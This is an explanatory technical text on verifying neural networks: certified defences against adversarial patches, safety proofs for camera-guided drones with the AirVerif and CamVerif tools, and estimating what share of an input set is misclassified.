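A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other, which leaves far fewer possible sets of changed pixels. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, while there are about 10^50 ways to choose 25 pixels from anywhere in the image.

If the patch's pattern is known, a user can paste it in every position and run the classifier each time, as VeriVis does for occlusion. If an attacker can print any pattern on a 5×5 patch, a verifier can instead bound one box per position, in which the 25 covered pixels take any colour. It can also use larger windows to check several positions at once. A 6×6 window contains four patch positions, so 14 × 14 = 196 windows cover every position in the image.

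Letting 75 colour values range from 0 to 255 usually makes the bounds very loose in an ordinary network. Researchers have therefore designed classifiers whose robustness to patches is easier to prove. A defence that Levine and Feizi published in 2020 classifies the picture many times, each time from a narrow vertical band with everything else hidden, and outputs the most common label.

A 32-pixel-wide image has 32 four-pixel-wide bands if those that run off the right edge continue on the left. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight of them. In the worst case, all eight votes switch from the correct label to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by 16 votes. If the correct label leads by more than 16, no patch of that width can change the result, wherever it is and whatever it shows.

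This proof needs no bounds on neurons because it assumes that the patch controls every vote it can reach. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reported a certified accuracy of about 57.6% and an ordinary accuracy of 83.8%. An earlier defence by Chiang and colleagues, which used interval bounds, reached at most 30.3% certified and 47.8% ordinary accuracy. The proof covers only the voting classifier, not the network when it receives a whole picture, and classifying each picture now takes 32 runs. Deng and colleagues note that hiding parts of the input gives strong guarantees but makes the classifier much slower.

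### Every position of a camera

Moving a camera changes the whole picture, but its position takes only three numbers to describe. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues list all the pictures a drone can receive from a small region of space. The drone flies through a computer-generated scene made of triangles. About 30 times a second, a network classifies a 49×49 picture from its camera as "left", "straight" or "right", and the drone moves accordingly. They aim to prove that the drone reaches its target without a collision from every starting point in a cube 1 cm wide.

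The cube contains infinitely many positions, but the image software rounds the corners of each triangle to whole pixels. Let the camera be at (x, y, z) and a corner at (x₀, y₀, z₀). The corner then appears in pixel column

⌊ l(x₀ − x) / (w(z − z₀)) ⌋,

where l is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel on the sensor, and the brackets mean rounding down. A similar formula gives the row. As long as no corner moves into another pixel, the picture stays exactly the same. Habeeb and colleagues call a set of camera positions with identical pictures an invariant region.

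AirVerif picks a position in the cube, calculates its invariant region, removes that region and repeats until nothing is left. It runs the network once per region, moves the whole region according to the resulting command and divides it again. As with critical parameter values, the tool doesn't need access to the network's weights.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The basic version of AirVerif settled only nine of 18 test cases within 30 minutes. A second version groups regions with the same command, encloses each group in a convex set and moves the set. If the set hits an obstacle, the tool traces the movement back to check whether a real flight could cause the collision. This version proved scenes safe in about 3 to 40 minutes. But for a scene with 786 edges, it couldn't divide the full cube and instead proved safety for a region a quarter of the size.

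Rough arithmetic shows why detailed scenes are a problem. With the drone's camera, a corner 10 metres away moves to the next pixel column when the camera moves sideways by about 15 cm. As the camera crosses a 1 cm cube, only about one such corner in 15 changes column. But with 1,000 such corners in view, about 70 change column and about 90 change row. Together, these changes divide a cross-section of the cube into more than 6,000 regions, without counting those added by forward movement.

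### From identical pictures to interval images

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, a follow-up study by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, replaces the full list of images with bounds on their pixels. For each region of space, the study's tool, CamVerif, calculates an interval image, which stores the lowest and highest possible red, green and blue values of every pixel. α,β-CROWN then determines which commands the network could give for any image within those bounds.

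CamVerif enumerates the views of only one triangle at a time. If two triangles each have ten views from a region, it examines 20 views instead of up to 100 combinations. It also records how far away each triangle could be at each pixel. Suppose a red triangle always covers a pixel at a distance of 10 to 10.5 metres, and a green one is at least 20 metres away. The pixel must then be red, so the tool ignores the green triangle there. If the red triangle covers the pixel from only some camera positions, the pixel's interval must also include green and the background colour.

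Like other enclosures, an interval image contains pictures that no camera position can produce, so CamVerif may find a collision that can't happen. It then traces the collision back to the region where it began, divides that region into smaller cubes and calculates new interval images. It uses invariant regions only for the cubes that are still undecided after several rounds, and this last step makes the method complete.

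On one scene with buildings and 5,187 edges, AirVerif found only 22 invariant regions in more than nine hours. CamVerif calculated an interval image for the whole starting cube in three minutes and proved the scene safe in 48 minutes.

AirVerif did not finish on any of the twelve scenes with more than 700 edges. CamVerif settled all twelve, taking between 39 minutes and 82 hours each. The largest scene, with 95,850 edges, took 76 hours. The targets in these scenes were 6.5 or 10.5 metres away. In five tests with a target 25.5 metres away, CamVerif had found neither a proof nor a collision after 20 hours.

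Enumeration can still be faster on small scenes. Of the 15 cases that both tools finished, AirVerif was clearly faster in five and CamVerif in four. In one scene with 39 edges, AirVerif took about two minutes, while CamVerif took more than three hours because it had to divide the region into 240 pieces to rule out false collisions.

Both tools prove safety only in a computer-generated scene where the camera always points in the same direction and the obstacles don't move. A real camera doesn't round the corners of objects to whole pixels, so invariant regions wouldn't exist in the same form. Habeeb and colleagues cite an experiment in which 93.3% of driving runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. That suggests simulation is useful, but a proof about a simulated scene doesn't guarantee a safe real flight.

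### How much of the set fails?

Ordinary verification stops at the first counterexample, so it gives the same answer whether one image in a set is misclassified or nearly all of them are. Enumeration gives an exact count of the misclassified images in a finite set, and the equivalent for a continuous set is the fraction of its volume that is misclassified.

Habeeb and colleagues describe a method by Corsi and colleagues that repeatedly divides the input ranges, checks each piece and reports the percentage of the input area that violates the property. The running example with the margin 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows how such a calculation can work. Let x now range from −2 to 2. Because the margin is 1.2 − |x|, the label is wrong for 40% of the range. Both halves behave the same way, so it is enough to divide the range from 0 to 2:

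| Piece | Limits on the margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1.2 | all correct |
| 1 to 1.25 | −0.05 to 0.2 | undecided |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | −0.3 to −0.05 | all wrong |
| 1.5 to 2 | −0.8 to −0.3 | all wrong |

The share that fails is therefore between 37.5% and 50%. Halving the undecided piece lowers the upper limit to 43.75%. Further halving brings the limits closer to 40%, but one piece always contains the point 1.2, where the label changes, so the limits never meet.

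An exact method instead splits the set at the points where neurons switch on or off. For x above 0, the margin is 1.2 − x, so the label is wrong for x between 1.2 and 2, exactly 40% of the half from 0 to 2. NNV's exact analysis with star sets finds such regions in larger networks, but calculating the volume of a region with thousands of dimensions is hard.

Exact counting is also harder in theory than finding one counterexample. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, the margin is zero only at the formula's solutions. Counting the inputs that violate the property would therefore mean counting the solutions, which researchers believe is much harder than deciding whether one exists.

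Sampling avoids these problems but gives only a probabilistic answer. If a user draws n independent random inputs from the set and the label is wrong for k of them, k/n estimates the failing share. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. This margin doesn't depend on the number of neurons or pixels, so sampling works even for networks that no verifier can handle.

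Sampling can't show that the failing share is zero. If all 10,000 samples are correct, the user can say with 99% confidence that less than 0.05% of the set fails. For noise of one grey level on a CIFAR-10 image, that still allows more than 10^1462 misclassified images. The estimate also depends on how the user draws the samples. If all camera positions are equally likely in the test but the drone usually starts near one edge of the cube, the failing share in use may be quite different.

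The AirVerif paper compares region-based search with simulated flights from random starting points, giving each method 30 minutes per scene. In seven of nine scenes, the simulation found no collisions, while the region-based search found between one and twelve. In the other two, where collisions were more common, the simulation found its first collision within a second, while the region-based search took 97 and 357 seconds. The region-based search counts colliding paths rather than measuring their volume, so its totals don't show what share of the starting positions is unsafe.
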